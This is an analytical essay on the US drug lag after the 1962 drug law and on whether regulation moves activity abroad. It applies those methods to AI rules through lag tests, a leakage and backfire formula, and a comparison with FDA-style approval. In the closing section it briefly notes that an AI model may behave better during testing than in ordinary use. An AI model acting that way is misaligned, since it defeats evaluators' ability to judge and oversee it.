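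None of these studies can isolate the effect of the 1962 law, because they all start in or after that year. They compare two systems of regulation, and Grabowski points out in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) that many of the differences between the systems were older than the law. They also count only drugs that were sold somewhere, so if the law had stopped a company from developing a drug, it would not appear in any measure of the lag.

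### Five explanations for the decline

Introductions of new drugs fell in both the United States and Britain during the 1960s. Grabowski and colleagues discuss five explanations for the American decline: stricter regulation, a decline confined to unimportant drugs, a shortage of research opportunities, caution after thalidomide, and more expensive safety science.

Regulation had become more demanding. The FDA's average time to approve a new drug rose from about seven months before 1962 to 27 months after 1967. One estimate put the cost of developing a drug at $1.2 million in 1962 and $11.5 million in 1972, though costs can rise for many reasons. Evidence from inside the agency is more direct. Wardell reports that the FDA approved no new blood pressure drugs from 1963 to 1973, while new ones continued to appear in Britain. Approvals picked up after new managers took over the responsible division,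 although the law had not changed. According to Grabowski, the head of the FDA's drug bureau acknowledged that some medical officers reviewing heart and lung drugs had been too conservative.

The FDA claimed at the Nelson hearings that important new drugs had not become scarcer, but support for this claim depends on which of the agency's own lists one uses. Grabowski sets out four that it produced between 1971 and 1974. The number of important drugs fell from 76 in 1957–61 to 45 in 1965–69 on the 1971 list, but only from 22 to 18 on the 1974 list. Of the drugs introduced in 1959, the agency considered 21 important in 1971 and only four in 1974.

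Sales also count against the FDA's claim. American and foreign companies introduced 233 new chemical entities in the United States in 1957–61, and these captured 20 percent of drug sales. In 1967–71 they introduced 76, which captured 5.5 percent. If only trivial drugs had disappeared, the share of sales should have fallen proportionally much less than the number of drugs, but it fell slightly more. Sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, as the dispute over Peltzman's estimate showed, but they would have to be a very poor one for these figures to be consistent with a loss of only trivial drugs.

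The agency then argued that companies had used up the easier discoveries. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, pointed out that new drugs had also become scarcer in England, France and Germany, where the rules were less strict. Sceptics answered that governments were spending heavily on basic medical research, which ought to have created new opportunities. Wardell called the agency's explanation "transparently specious". That goes too far, because British research also became much less productive, and the 1962 law cannot fully explain that decline.

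The economist Stanley Lebergott had told a Senate hearing that thalidomide alone would have changed the industry. Patients and doctors had become wary of new drugs, and no large company would risk its reputation on one as readily as before. He thought fewer adventurous drugs would have entered trials even if the whole FDA staff had taken two years off. American figures are hard to use as a test of this because the scare and the law came in the same year. An executive at the drug company Eli Lilly offered the fifth explanation, that tests for poisoning and birth defects had become more sophisticated and more expensive. Companies would have adopted many of these tests without any legal duty, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations.

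### Baily's measure of depletion

Martin Baily, another economist, had tried to separate regulation from the shortage of opportunities using American data alone. His measure of productivity was N/E, the number of new drugs that American companies discovered and introduced in a year, divided by their research spending about five years earlier. For 1954 to 1969 he estimated:

log(N/E) = 4.71 − 1.34·D − 0.039·P

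D represents the law and is 0 until 1961 and 1 afterwards. P represents depletion, the idea that a period rich in discoveries leaves fewer for later. It is the average number of drugs introduced each year between seven and thirteen years earlier. In this equation, one more drug a year in that earlier period lowers productivity by about 4 percent. The law lowers the logarithm of productivity by 1.34, so each new drug requires 3.8 times as much research. The equation accounted for 95 percent of the variation, and both effects were statistically significant.

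When Grabowski and colleagues added the years up to 1974, the coefficient for the measure of depletion shrank from 0.039 to 0.003 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The coefficient for the law rose to 2.26, which would mean that the law had made new drugs almost ten times as expensive.

The way Baily built P, the measure of depletion, suggests why it failed. For 1969 it averages the years 1956 to 1962, when new drugs were plentiful. For 1974 it averages 1961 to 1967, when they were much scarcer. P therefore implies that opportunities recovered in the early 1970s, but productivity kept falling. Because the equation allows only two explanations, depletion and the law, it attributes the continuing decline to the law. The tenfold estimate of regulation's effect is therefore no more reliable than P.

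### Britain as the control country

Grabowski and colleagues looked for a country that had seen the same changes as the United States except the 1962 law. British companies had access to the same scientific opportunities and new safety tests as American ones. Thalidomide had been on sale in Britain, so caution should have been at least as strong there. But British rules remained lighter. Ceccoli (2002), in *Divergent Paths to Drug Regulation*, describes British control as largely informal and American control as centralised. From 1963 a British committee reviewed the safety of new drugs before sale, much as the FDA had done since 1938, but companies did not have to prove formally that a drug worked until 1971.

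Grabowski and colleagues calculated how many new drugs each country's laboratories produced per million dollars of research spending, adjusting for inflation and allowing five years between spending and launch.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, American productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 (0.232 ÷ 0.039) and British productivity by a factor of 2.8 (0.408 ÷ 0.144). If causes other than the law reduced productivity equally in both countries, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about 2.1 (5.9 ÷ 2.8) in the American decline. On that assumption, the law roughly doubled the research cost of a new drug, while other causes, which Peltzman had not allowed for, nearly tripled it.

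The division depends heavily on 1960 and 1961, the only years before the law for which they had British figures. They therefore also fitted an equation to American data from 1954 to 1974:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85·D − 0.10·T₁ − 0.15·T₂

D again represents the law, and T₁ and T₂ count the years before and after 1960. The 0.15 is the decline estimated from British data, about 15 percent a year, which they imposed on the United States after 1960 in place of Baily's measure. Estimated from the American data, the decline would have been about 9 percent a year. Using the steeper British rate attributes more of the decline to other causes and less to the law. The law's remaining effect is the 0.85, and since e to the power 0.85 is 2.3, the law made a new drug 2.3 times as expensive.

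They then varied their assumptions. When they used the FDA's approval time instead of a simple before-and-after switch, the factor fell to about 1.9. Development had also slowed, so they let the gap between spending and launch grow from two and a half years to eight, which gave factors of 2.2 with the switch and 1.8 with approval times. They estimated that cost had risen by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3.

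Doubling the cost per drug halves the number of drugs that a research budget can produce. This estimate assumes that the budget does not change. Grabowski and colleagues cite a calculation by David Schwartzman that the return on drug research fell from 22.8 percent in the early 1960s to 6.6 percent for drugs introduced in 1966–72. If that is right, companies had reason to cut their research budgets later, and the number of new drugs would eventually fall by more than half.

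### How far Britain can serve as a control

Britain also tightened its rules, in 1963 and 1971. If the 1963 safety reviews made British research less productive, regulation caused part of the British decline, and dividing the American decline by the whole British decline makes the American law look less costly than it was. Grabowski and colleagues tested for a break in the British figures at that point and found no statistically significant one, but the test was weak because it had only eleven years of data. Its central estimate was that the cost of a British drug rose by about 40 percent, with too much uncertainty to rule out no effect.

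They dealt with the 1971 change by ending the British trend in 1970. If they had used the figures for 1970–74, the same division would have given a factor of only 1.2, because British productivity fell by more than half in that period. They suggest that the new British law caused the fall. Yet Ceccoli cites evidence that the new system added only three to five months to the clearance of trials and three to six months to a licence application, which seems too little to explain such a large drop. Both countries may instead have gone through the same decline, with the United States going through it sooner. In that case, part of the factor of two reflects a difference in timing rather than a lasting effect of the American law.

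Other differences between the countries could make the estimate too high. Wardell and Lasagna warn that countries differ in the pressure of lawsuits, company habits and how medicines are paid for. If fear of lawsuits after thalidomide grew more in the United States than in Britain, the comparison would attribute the effect of that difference to the law.

The echo effect works in the opposite direction. Between 1962 and 1974, American companies made 38 to 47 percent of drug sales in Britain, according to Grabowski. Before 1962 they usually launched a drug at home and exported it afterwards, so when the FDA held up a drug, or a company abandoned one because of the new rules, Britain went without it too. Companies took years to start launching more of their drugs abroad first. The number of American discoveries reaching Britain fell steeply during the 1960s, which accounted for much of the British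 decline. Schmidt's evidence that new drugs had become scarce everywhere therefore partly reflected the effects of the American law.

Grabowski and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only drugs discovered in British laboratories. They could not remove it, because British companies also developed drugs with American customers in mind, and the FDA generally wanted trials repeated in the United States. If British productivity would have fallen by a factor of 2.5 instead of 2.8 without the American law, the law's effect would be 5.9 ÷ 2.5, or about 2.4, instead of 2.1.

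The echo effect is also the reverse of leakage. In the 1960s the law seems to have left Britain with fewer new drugs, because many of the drugs that American companies gave up were ones they would have sold in both countries. If the law had mainly pushed drug development out of the United States, Britain should have gained new drugs.

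## What followed the drug lag: work abroad and faster American review

After the 1962 law, American companies changed where they launched and tested their drugs, although Britain did not gain new drugs from the law. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) looked at drugs from American laboratories that went on sale in Britain between 1960 and 1974 and recorded when each one reached the United States.

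| British launch | American-discovered drugs | Earlier in the US | Same year | Later in the US | Not in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–62 | 57 | 38 | 13 | 5 | 1 |
| 1963–65 | 33 | 16 | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| 1966–68 | 24 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 1969–71 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 1972–74 | 28 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 12 |

In 1960–62, the United States got 6 of the 57 drugs later than Britain or not at all. In 1972–74, it got 18 of 28 later or not at all, and preliminary figures for France and Germany looked similar. The last row overstates how many drugs never reached Americans, because a drug launched in Britain in 1974 had had little time to reach the United States. But among drugs that reached both countries, the share arriving later in the United States still rose from 5 of 56 to 6 of 16. Over the same years, the number of American discoveries reaching Britain halved.

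The companies also began to test drugs abroad. Lasagna and Wardell studied 15 American companies that accounted for 80 percent of the country's drug research spending. Before 1966 these companies ran virtually all their first human tests in the United States, but by 1974 they tested about half of their new compounds abroad first. Research spending moved abroad much less. American companies spent 15.4 percent of their research money abroad in 1974, although that share had doubled within a few years.

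This was only partly relocation, because the FDA still wanted trials repeated in the United States. Fewer than one in ten drugs that entered human trials reached the market, so a company could test many compounds abroad, drop the failures, and repeat the trials only for the few that remained. The testing that left the United States permanently was probably mostly of drugs that failed.

Small companies could not easily do this. They could license a drug to a foreign partner, but Grabowski and Vernon thought such deals too costly to be a good substitute for foreign operations. The number of companies introducing at least one new drug in the United States fell from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. The four largest companies' share of new-drug sales doubled from 24 to 49 percent, while their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26 percent. Large multinationals seem to have displaced smaller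 companies, but both had to satisfy the same American regulator, so this is not evidence that less careful companies gained.

### The ban on exporting unapproved drugs

American law also forbade companies to export most new drugs for sale before the FDA had approved them at home, so a company that wanted to launch a drug first in Britain had to make it abroad. No other major drug-producing country had such a ban, according to *The U.S. Export of "Pipeline" Therapeutic Drugs* (Cook, 1987). American companies set up foreign subsidiaries and exported from them to other countries, which also freed the companies from American standards on consumer protection and information.

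Senator Orrin Hatch argued that the ban hardly affected which drugs foreign patients received, because companies could lawfully make any drug abroad. Representative Henry Waxman was more worried that companies would sell drugs the FDA had found unsafe to countries with no approval system of their own. Congress compromised in the Drug Export Amendments Act of 1986. A company could export a drug the FDA had not approved to any of 21 listed countries, including Britain, Japan and Australia, if the importing country had approved it. The company also had to be actively seeking American approval and had to meet American manufacturing standards. The importer had to agree not to send the drug to unlisted countries. Drugs that the FDA had rejected could still not be exported.

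Nobody knew how much work the ban had driven out. Hatch cited a forecast that reform would add $1.76 billion in exports and 40,000 jobs each year. A more conservative forecast was $21.7 million and 2,482 jobs. Arguing against the reform in *Treading in Trouble*, Yriart (1985) pointed out that each large American company already manufactured in 30 to 50 countries. Companies also chose sites for cheap labour, low taxes and closeness to customers. Several industry representatives admitted to Congress that a new law would only make the United States a "candidate" for new plants.

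Even after the reform, many members of Congress still thought in 1995 that the remaining export limits encouraged companies to build factories overseas, according to *FDA Export Reform* (1995), a letter from GAO, Congress's audit office. Congress simplified the rules again in 1996. Companies may now export an unapproved drug to any country whose laws allow the drug, if a listed country has approved it, as FDA's *Export Requirements for Unapproved Drugs* explains.

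The export ban gave companies this reason to move factories because it applied only to factories in the United States, and a company could escape it by building one in Ireland. The approval requirement alone would not have done so, since it applied to every drug sold to Americans, wherever it was made. Congress was therefore able to remove much of the incentive to leave without weakening drug approval at home.

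### Early trials in China and Australia

The present concern is that American companies increasingly run Phase 1 trials in China and Australia. The best recent figures cover early drug development more broadly, from laboratory discovery to early trials. Georgetown University's *Over the Past Decade, Early-Stage Drug Innovation Shifted Toward China* (2026) summarises So-Yeon Kang and Yunan Ji's count of programmes, each meaning one drug under development for one disease. The world total rose from 10,417 programmes in 2015 to 18,999 in 2024. The American share fell from 48 to 37 percent, and the Chinese share rose from 8 to 32 percent.

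A country's share of a growing total can fall without any work leaving. These percentages imply that American programmes increased from about 5,000 to about 7,100, while Chinese programmes increased from 829 to 6,145. Kang and Ji assigned each programme to the country where the company that started it has its headquarters, so a drug that a Boston company first tests in Shanghai or Melbourne still counts as American. The count therefore shows how fast Chinese companies have grown, but not how many American trials moved to China or Australia.

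Chinese companies had help unrelated to American rules. ITIF's *China’s Burgeoning Biopharmaceutical Competitiveness Demands a US Response* (2026) lists subsidies, science parks, recruitment of scientists, stronger intellectual property protection and more research funding, along with faster drug review. Drug regulation may also not fully explain the American drug industry's decline in the 1970s, because the National Academies noted that American shares of sales and innovation had declined in many industries.

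American officials nevertheless believe that trials are leaving because the United States is slow. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, the acting head of the agency's centre for biological drugs, writes that Phase 1 trials may take up to two years in the United States but only nine months in China. He attributes some of the delay to the FDA, because its guidance is not specific to Phase 1 and companies that fear a hold on their trial submit more data than the agency needs. Further delays come after the FDA has agreed to a trial, while ethics boards review it, hospitals negotiate contracts and doctors look for patients. The agency's formal decision on whether a trial may start takes at most 30 days, a small part of a gap of up to 15 months.

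Chinese trials are also cheaper, according to *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*, an article in Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen. A dispute over fees suggests how much money matters to companies. The FDA proposed charging them more if they ran Phase 1 trials abroad, according to BioSpace's *FDA Eyes Higher User Fees for Companies Holding Phase I Studies Abroad*. The industry resisted, and the negotiators replaced a $10 million penalty for first trials abroad with a discount of about $2 million for trials at home, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The discount would apply to drugs with at least one early trial anchored in the United States after 1 October 2027, according to Axios' *Trump administration puts "America First" twist on drug reviews* (2026).

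The discount may change few decisions. *For PDUFA VIII, the Most Valuable Incentive May Be Time*, an opinion article in BioSpace, points out that a company would receive the discount when applying for approval, years after choosing where to run the first trial, and argues that small companies care more about speed. The government has also tried to offer them speed. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) describes reforms meant to attract early trials back to the United States. In September the FDA began a pilot programme in which research institutions help companies prepare for such trials.

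### How careful the host countries are

Australia is hard to describe as a careless jurisdiction. It has been on the American export list since 1986, and the law that created the list required countries joining it to have experts review whether drugs were safe and effective, and to have rules on manufacturing, labelling and the reporting of adverse reactions. China was not on the original list. These criteria are an imperfect guide because they concern drugs on sale rather than early trials, and a country can have good laws without enforcing them.

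Four senior officials raise more direct concerns in the FDA's *Good Clinical Practices Are Not Optional* (2026), writing that foreign trial sites are harder and more expensive to inspect, particularly without warning, and that the host country may lack the capacity or authority to supervise trials as the FDA would expect. In a passage quoted by Worst Pills, Best Pills, they add that audits have uncovered invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed adverse events. They also worry that volunteers in some countries may not be able to consent freely. These problems are serious, but individual cases of fraud don't show whether fraud is more common in Chinese trials than in American ones.

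American patients keep most of their protection when a trial moves, because the FDA still decides whether a company may sell them the drug. Any trial a company submits must meet the agency's standards, wherever it took place. Volunteers abroad have less protection, because if a drug fails early and the company never submits the data, the FDA may never examine how they were treated. But Axios' *China's rise threatens the drug world's status quo* (2026) reports a warning by Pazdur and Usdin that American patients may have to wait longer for experimental treatments. The FDA may also have to judge drugs tested only on Chinese patients, and the results might not hold for Americans.

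### User fees and the end of the lag

Congress took a different approach to delay in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to review their applications and the agency commits to deadlines. Approval took 27 months on average in the years after 1967, while the FDA now reviews a complete application in six to ten months. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the older figure covers all the time up to approval and the newer one covers a single round of review. The fees were also not the only change between those dates.

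Companies also began to launch many more drugs in the United States first. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* (Olson, 2013) cites a count by Grabowski and Wang of new chemical entities by where they were first launched. Between 1982–92 and 1993–2003, the number launched first in the United States rose from 44 to 156, and the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. The combined total hardly changed, from 304 to 307, so the United States had moved up in the order of launches.

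Varol, Costa-Font and McGuire (2010), in *Do International Launch Strategies of Pharmaceutical Corporations Respond to Changes*, credit an earlier law, the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, with the first fall in American launch delays. The act gave companies back up to five years of the patent time they had lost to testing and review. The study followed 845 drugs from their first launch anywhere to their launch in each of the main markets. For drugs first launched between 1960 and 1984, the median delay was about eight years in the United States and three in Britain and Germany. For those first launched between 1984 and 1995, the American delay fell to three years, while the British and German delays fell by only about one year. After 1995, companies launched most drugs in the United States immediately.

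The dates Varol and colleagues use to group drugs don't separate the effects of the patent law from those of the user fees. A drug that went on sale in Germany in 1991 and in the United States in 1994 belongs to their middle group, even though it reached Americans after the user fees began. Kaitin and colleagues found no change in the lag behind Britain between 1978–82 and 1983–87, so the patent law had no visible effect in its first three years. The user fees fit the timing better, but they can't explain all of the change, because drugs spread faster to nearly all the countries Varol and colleagues studied, as companies became more international and governments aligned their requirements.

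The most recent delays also look shorter than they were, because the sample includes only drugs that had reached both the United States and Britain by 2008. A drug first launched in 2000 is included only if it reached both countries within eight years, while one launched in 1965 could have taken forty. This difference explains some of the fall in the median, but probably not the whole drop from eight years to almost nothing.

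### Whether earlier access made drugs less safe

A country that receives a drug late can learn from the patients who took it first. Clinical trials often miss rare side effects, interactions with other medicines, and harm to groups such as children and the elderly, which tend to appear only after wide use. Olson tested whether Americans had benefited from this, using reports of adverse reactions to drugs that the FDA approved between 1990 and 2004. For each drug, she counted the serious reactions, hospitalisations and deaths reported in the first two years after approval. She compared these counts with how long the drug had been on sale abroad before it reached the United States. Companies had launched 228 of the drugs abroad first, 149 of them in the European Union. She controlled for the disease, the age and sex of patients, and how long the FDA's review took.

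Drugs with a longer lag had fewer reported reactions after American approval, as one would expect if foreign experience had helped. But drugs launched first in the United States also had fewer serious reactions than drugs launched first abroad, although they had not been sold anywhere before. Olson split the sample by novelty to check whether companies were simply launching safer imitations in America first. The coefficient for serious reactions was −0.54 for less novel drugs and −0.53 for novel ones, with standard errors of 0.22 and 0.25. Both would mean about 40 percent fewer reports in the usual statistical model for counts, so imitations do not explain the difference. Olson suggests that companies may choose the United States first when they have an especially strong application.

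If that is right, launching a given drug in America first would not make it safer. Its application would have been strong either way, and American patients would lose the benefit of foreign experience with it. The better record of drugs launched first in the United States therefore does not prove that closing the lag was free of risk.

Two weaknesses in the data affect the estimated benefit of waiting in opposite directions. The FDA particularly encourages doctors to report unexpected reactions, so a drug with a long history abroad may produce fewer reports because its dangers are already known. That would make waiting look more useful than it was. The study also includes only drugs that the FDA approved. If a drug proved dangerous in Europe and its maker never brought it to America, waiting protected Americans completely, but the drug is not in the data. Abraham and Davis, whom Olson cites,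 found that the FDA had delayed or kept out risky drugs that the British regulator approved. Cook likewise writes that Britain required less testing before sale and more monitoring afterwards, and recalled a higher share of its drugs.

Grabowski and Wang found something different in their 2008 study of user fees and patient safety. In one check, drugs launched first abroad had slightly fewer adverse reactions than drugs launched first in the United States, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Olson points out that they did not include the length of the lag. A drug launched first abroad may come with a weaker application but also with years of foreign experience. A test that leaves out those years combines the two effects, which could cancel each other out. The studies may therefore be compatible, but that does not prove Olson's explanation.

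The fees themselves do not seem to have made approved drugs more dangerous. In a 2008 study, Olson found no link between the user-fee period and adverse reactions after controlling for review time and other factors. This does not rule out some harm from shorter reviews. One regression in the 2013 study links them to more reported deaths, but the result is only weakly significant.

### How much was late and how much moved

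Late launches were far more common than relocation in the drug industry. Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had kept about 200 new drugs off the American market by 1970. Between 1963 and 1971, only nine American-discovered drugs went on sale in Britain without also reaching the United States. Even if the law was responsible for all nine, they amounted to less than a twentieth of Peltzman's estimate, or less than a tenth if the law's true effect was half as large as he thought. Most of the nine would probably have gone on sale in Britain anyway, so the law probably sent even fewer drugs there. Other countries may have received a few more.

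American companies moved a modest amount of research abroad. The foreign share of their research spending had doubled to 15.4 percent by 1974, an increase of about eight percentage points, and growing foreign markets could explain some of it. Factories may have moved more, since the export ban gave companies a direct reason to build abroad, but forecasts of what reform would bring back varied too widely to give a useful total.

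The lag delayed American patients' access to some valuable medicines by years, but it also spared them some of the side effects that foreign patients discovered first. Economists have estimated large gains to consumers from the faster reviews after 1992. Olson thinks these estimates are probably too high, because insured patients do not pay the full price of a drug, so their demand is a poor measure of what it is worth to them. When companies moved work abroad, the United States mainly lost jobs, exports and some of its oversight of early trials, while the companies gained earlier sales and a cheaper way to discard drugs that did not work.

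## How to tell a real lag or leak from an apparent one

A company may release a product late in a strictly regulated country for reasons unrelated to the regulation. Economists spent decades separating the effects of the 1962 drug law from those of other changes in the 1960s, and their methods suggest what to look for when a company blames a law for a missing AI product. A later study of drug launches shows how easily people could blame the wrong rule.

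### Late drug launches and low prices

*The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2003) tracks when 85 new chemical entities, all launched in the United States or Britain between 1994 and 1998, went on sale to outpatients in 25 countries. By September 1999, only 1,167 of about 2,120 possible launches had taken place. The United States had 73 of the drugs, Germany 66 and Britain 64, while New Zealand had 28, Portugal 26 and Japan 13. Drugs that reached the United States arrived an average of 4.2 months after their first launch anywhere, compared with 22.1 months for those that reached Portugal.

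Drugs can launch late in a country like Portugal, or not at all, because of pricing rules rather than a slow drug regulator. Besides approving a drug, most rich countries require the government to agree on its price or on what the health system will pay. The United States, Britain and Germany did not require companies to agree a price before launch, and they had the most launches. A company may stay out of Portugal rather than accept a low price there, because traders can buy the drug cheaply in Portugal and resell it in Britain, and other governments may use the Portuguese price as a benchmark for their own.

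Danzon and colleagues could not simply compare launch prices, since a drug that never launches has no price. They used the average price of competing drugs shortly before the new drug's first launch as the price its maker could expect. They then estimated the launch rate, which is roughly the chance that a drug not yet on sale in a country will go on sale there in the next month:

h(t) = λ(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

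Here λ(t) is a baseline rate that depends on the time since the drug's first launch, and each x is a possible influence, such as the logarithm of the expected price. Drugs that had not arrived by the end of the study still count, because every month without a launch lowers the estimated rate. Wardell's average lags left these drugs out.

Doubling the expected price raised the launch rate by about 18 percent (the coefficient for price was 0.235, and 2 to the power 0.235 is 1.18). The predicted chance of launch within a year was 32.5 percent for a drug with an average expected price, 50 percent if the price was two standard deviations above average, and 20 percent if it was two below.

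Companies also launched drugs sooner in larger markets and in their home countries. When Danzon and colleagues controlled only for drug type and company size, the American launch rate was about 49 percent higher than the British one. The difference disappeared once they also controlled for price, market size and home country.

Slow approval could still explain some of Portugal's delay, but 29 of the drugs allowed a cleaner test because a new procedure had given them approval throughout the European Union at once. Across the 14 EU countries studied, companies made 211 of 406 possible launches of these drugs. They launched 23 of the drugs in Sweden, 12 in Spain, eight in Italy and five in Portugal. Approval timing cannot explain these differences, which Danzon and colleagues attribute to the national systems for setting prices and paying for drugs.

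Japan was an exception. It got few drugs even though it had the highest average expected price in the study. Danzon and colleagues blame slow official approval of both the drugs and their prices.

AstraZeneca, a drug company with an interest in higher prices, funded the study and employed one of its authors. The study also has no before-and-after comparison, because cross-border resale was already a major threat when the data begin. Among the 29 drugs, the effect of price was no longer statistically significant once the model allowed for all other differences between countries. But the launch counts for those drugs don't depend on the price model, and they show that a large lag can exist without any difference in approval.

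### Six tests for a lag

| Test | Evidence for a lag caused by the rule | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delays start or grow after the rule's date | Delays were just as long before |
| Control country | The product arrives on time in a similar country without the rule | It is equally late there |
| Importance | Leading models are late | Only minor features are late |
| Dose | Products that face more requirements are later | Exempt products are just as late |
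| Rival causes | The delay remains after allowing for market size, language, computing power and capital | These account for the delay |
| Reversal | Products arrive soon after the government relaxes the rule | Nothing changes |

Unlike the other tests, the test of importance is about how much a lag matters. A rule may well delay a minor feature, but that delay does little harm.

A company may hold a product back when legislators propose a law, when they pass it, or when its duties begin to apply. Researchers should choose one of these dates before they look at the releases, because almost any delay will fall near one of them. They also need data from well before that date, since a trend may already be under way. The number of new American drugs, for example, was already falling before the 1962 drug law.

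The 29 centrally approved drugs suggest a way to test the effect of European AI law using only launch dates, by comparing them across EU countries. An EU regulation applies equally in Sweden and Portugal, so it cannot by itself explain why an AI product reaches one before the other. A comparison with a country outside the EU, such as Switzerland, is harder to interpret. If a company plans a single launch for the whole region, EU law may delay the Swiss release too, and the comparison would then understate the delay the law causes.

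The FDA's conflicting lists of important drugs show why researchers studying AI should choose a measure of importance in advance, such as a model's benchmark scores or how many users it has in other countries.

Many AI rules apply only above a threshold, which helps with the test of dose. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) describes American reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If such a rule delays releases, models just above the threshold should arrive later than models just below it. But developers might respond by training models slightly under the limit, and the comparison would miss that effect. Outsiders also need to know what a rule requires to run the test. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for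 testing AI models remains hidden*.

Causes other than regulation can be recognized by the different patterns they produce. If translation is holding up a product, Ireland should get it before Finland, although both have the same EU law. If the company is short of computing power, it should also limit access in countries without the rule. Scarce capital explains missing developers better than late products, because a region that had few well-funded AI companies before a law will probably have few afterwards. Nationality matters too. Danzon and colleagues found that drug companies launched about twice as fast in their home countries, after allowing for other differences. The leading AI developers are American, and they may also launch faster at home even if no foreign law discourages them.

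The clearest reversal so far happened in the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Rasser (2026) notes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that they were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected partners, an arrangement known as trusted access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

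Here the delay began when the government intervened and ended when it relented. Researchers usually have to estimate what would have happened without an intervention, but Altman said so publicly on the day. The restriction also applied to a named model, so other causes of the delay are unlikely. Ordinary legislation will seldom produce such clear evidence, and reversing it may have slower effects, because a company that has already built a factory or a data centre abroad may keep it there.

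### Finding where the activity went

A product can pass all six tests without any leakage. To show leakage, an observer has to find the lost activity, or something very like it, under weaker rules or at a less careful company, and have some reason to think it would not have been there anyway. It counts against leakage if the developer cancelled the work, moved it to an equally strict country, or had started the foreign project before anyone proposed the rule. Growth abroad is not enough evidence. The rise in Chinese drug programmes, for example, did not show that American work had moved there.

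Relocated training may be possible to detect. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies providing it may be able to observe the training. An observer would then need to match a new training run abroad with one that a developer had given up at home.

Showing displacement requires evidence of what customers did. The forecasting firm Stratfor warned that American limits on frontier models could let Chinese rivals win at developing and selling competing models. The 18 days without Fable can be used to test that warning. For the outage to count as displacement, some of Fable's users must have switched to less carefully tested Chinese models because of it. The damage would be greater if they stayed with those models afterwards. Users who moved to an equally careful American company would not count, and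 those who waited for Fable to return would have experienced only a lag.

### When leakage makes a rule backfire

Leakage does not necessarily make a rule harmful, because the rule may also make the remaining work safer. Let A be the amount of risky activity before the rule, such as the number of large training runs a year, and let r be the risk per unit of activity. The rule reduces the activity to A′ and changes the risk per unit to r′. A share L (the leakage rate) of the removed activity reappears elsewhere, with a risk of q per unit.

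Risk before = A × r

Risk after = A′ × r′ + L × (A − A′) × q

Suppose a country has 100 training runs a year, each with one unit of risk. A rule reduces them to 90, and five of the missing ten move to another country, where each run is twice as risky. If the rule makes the remaining 90 runs no safer, the total risk is 90 + 5 × 2 = 100, the same as before. If it reduces the risk of each by a fifth, the total is 72 + 10 = 82.

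Rearranging the two equations shows that the rule backfires when:

L × q > r + (r − r′) × A′ ÷ (A − A′)

If the remaining work is no safer, the last part is zero and the rule backfires whenever L × q is greater than r. If runs elsewhere are twice as risky, the rule backfires when the leakage rate is above 50 percent. If they are four times as risky, the threshold falls to 25 percent. The number of runs that the rule removes affects the size of the damage but not this threshold, so a rule can backfire even if nearly all of the work stays.

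When most work stays, a modest improvement in its safety changes the result a great deal. In the example with r′ at 0.8, the right-hand side is 2.8. Even if all ten missing runs moved abroad, each would have to be more than 2.8 times as risky as before for the rule to increase total risk. If the rule removed 50 runs instead of ten, the right-hand side would fall to 1.2. Total risk would then be 90 if half of those runs moved to the riskier country, and 140 if all of them did.

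The formula gives equal weight to all training runs, although the developers most eager to leave may be the ones doing the most dangerous work. It also leaves out the rule's effects on others abroad. Foreign governments might copy the rule and make their own developers safer, or foreign developers might rush to overtake a constrained rival. Finally, the formula doesn't count the benefits people lose when useful work stops.

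For drugs, q was close to zero for Americans, so the 1962 law was unlikely to backfire on them in this way, no matter how much work moved abroad.

### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's combination of mandatory testing and the power to refuse approval. They argue that this works for drugs under conditions that frontier AI does not yet meet but might in future.

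One condition is a clearly defined product. A drug is a particular molecule, so researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients who took it. A developer or customer can change an AI model by training it further or connecting it to other software, either of which can make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. Researchers measuring a lag have the same difficulty, because a company might release a model in Europe on time but leave out one of its main features.

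Regulators also know most of what can go wrong with a drug. They know to look for liver damage, for example, and have established ways to measure how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell think it may be impossible to list all the harms AI could cause, let alone put probabilities on them. Testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, but they tend to look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had this weakness, since they did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. So nobody can yet measure r and q for AI the way researchers counted adverse reactions to drugs. Researchers can still use the backfire formula to work out how dangerous foreign work would have to be for a given rule to do more harm than good.

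Drugs mainly harm the people who take them, while someone can use an AI model to attack people who have never used one. In a more ordinary example from the AI Now Institute, an employer or a bank buys a system and its mistakes harm applicants, so the buyer has less reason to avoid a harmful product. Because such risks also cross borders, Carpenter and Ezell consider common international rules far more important for AI than for drugs.

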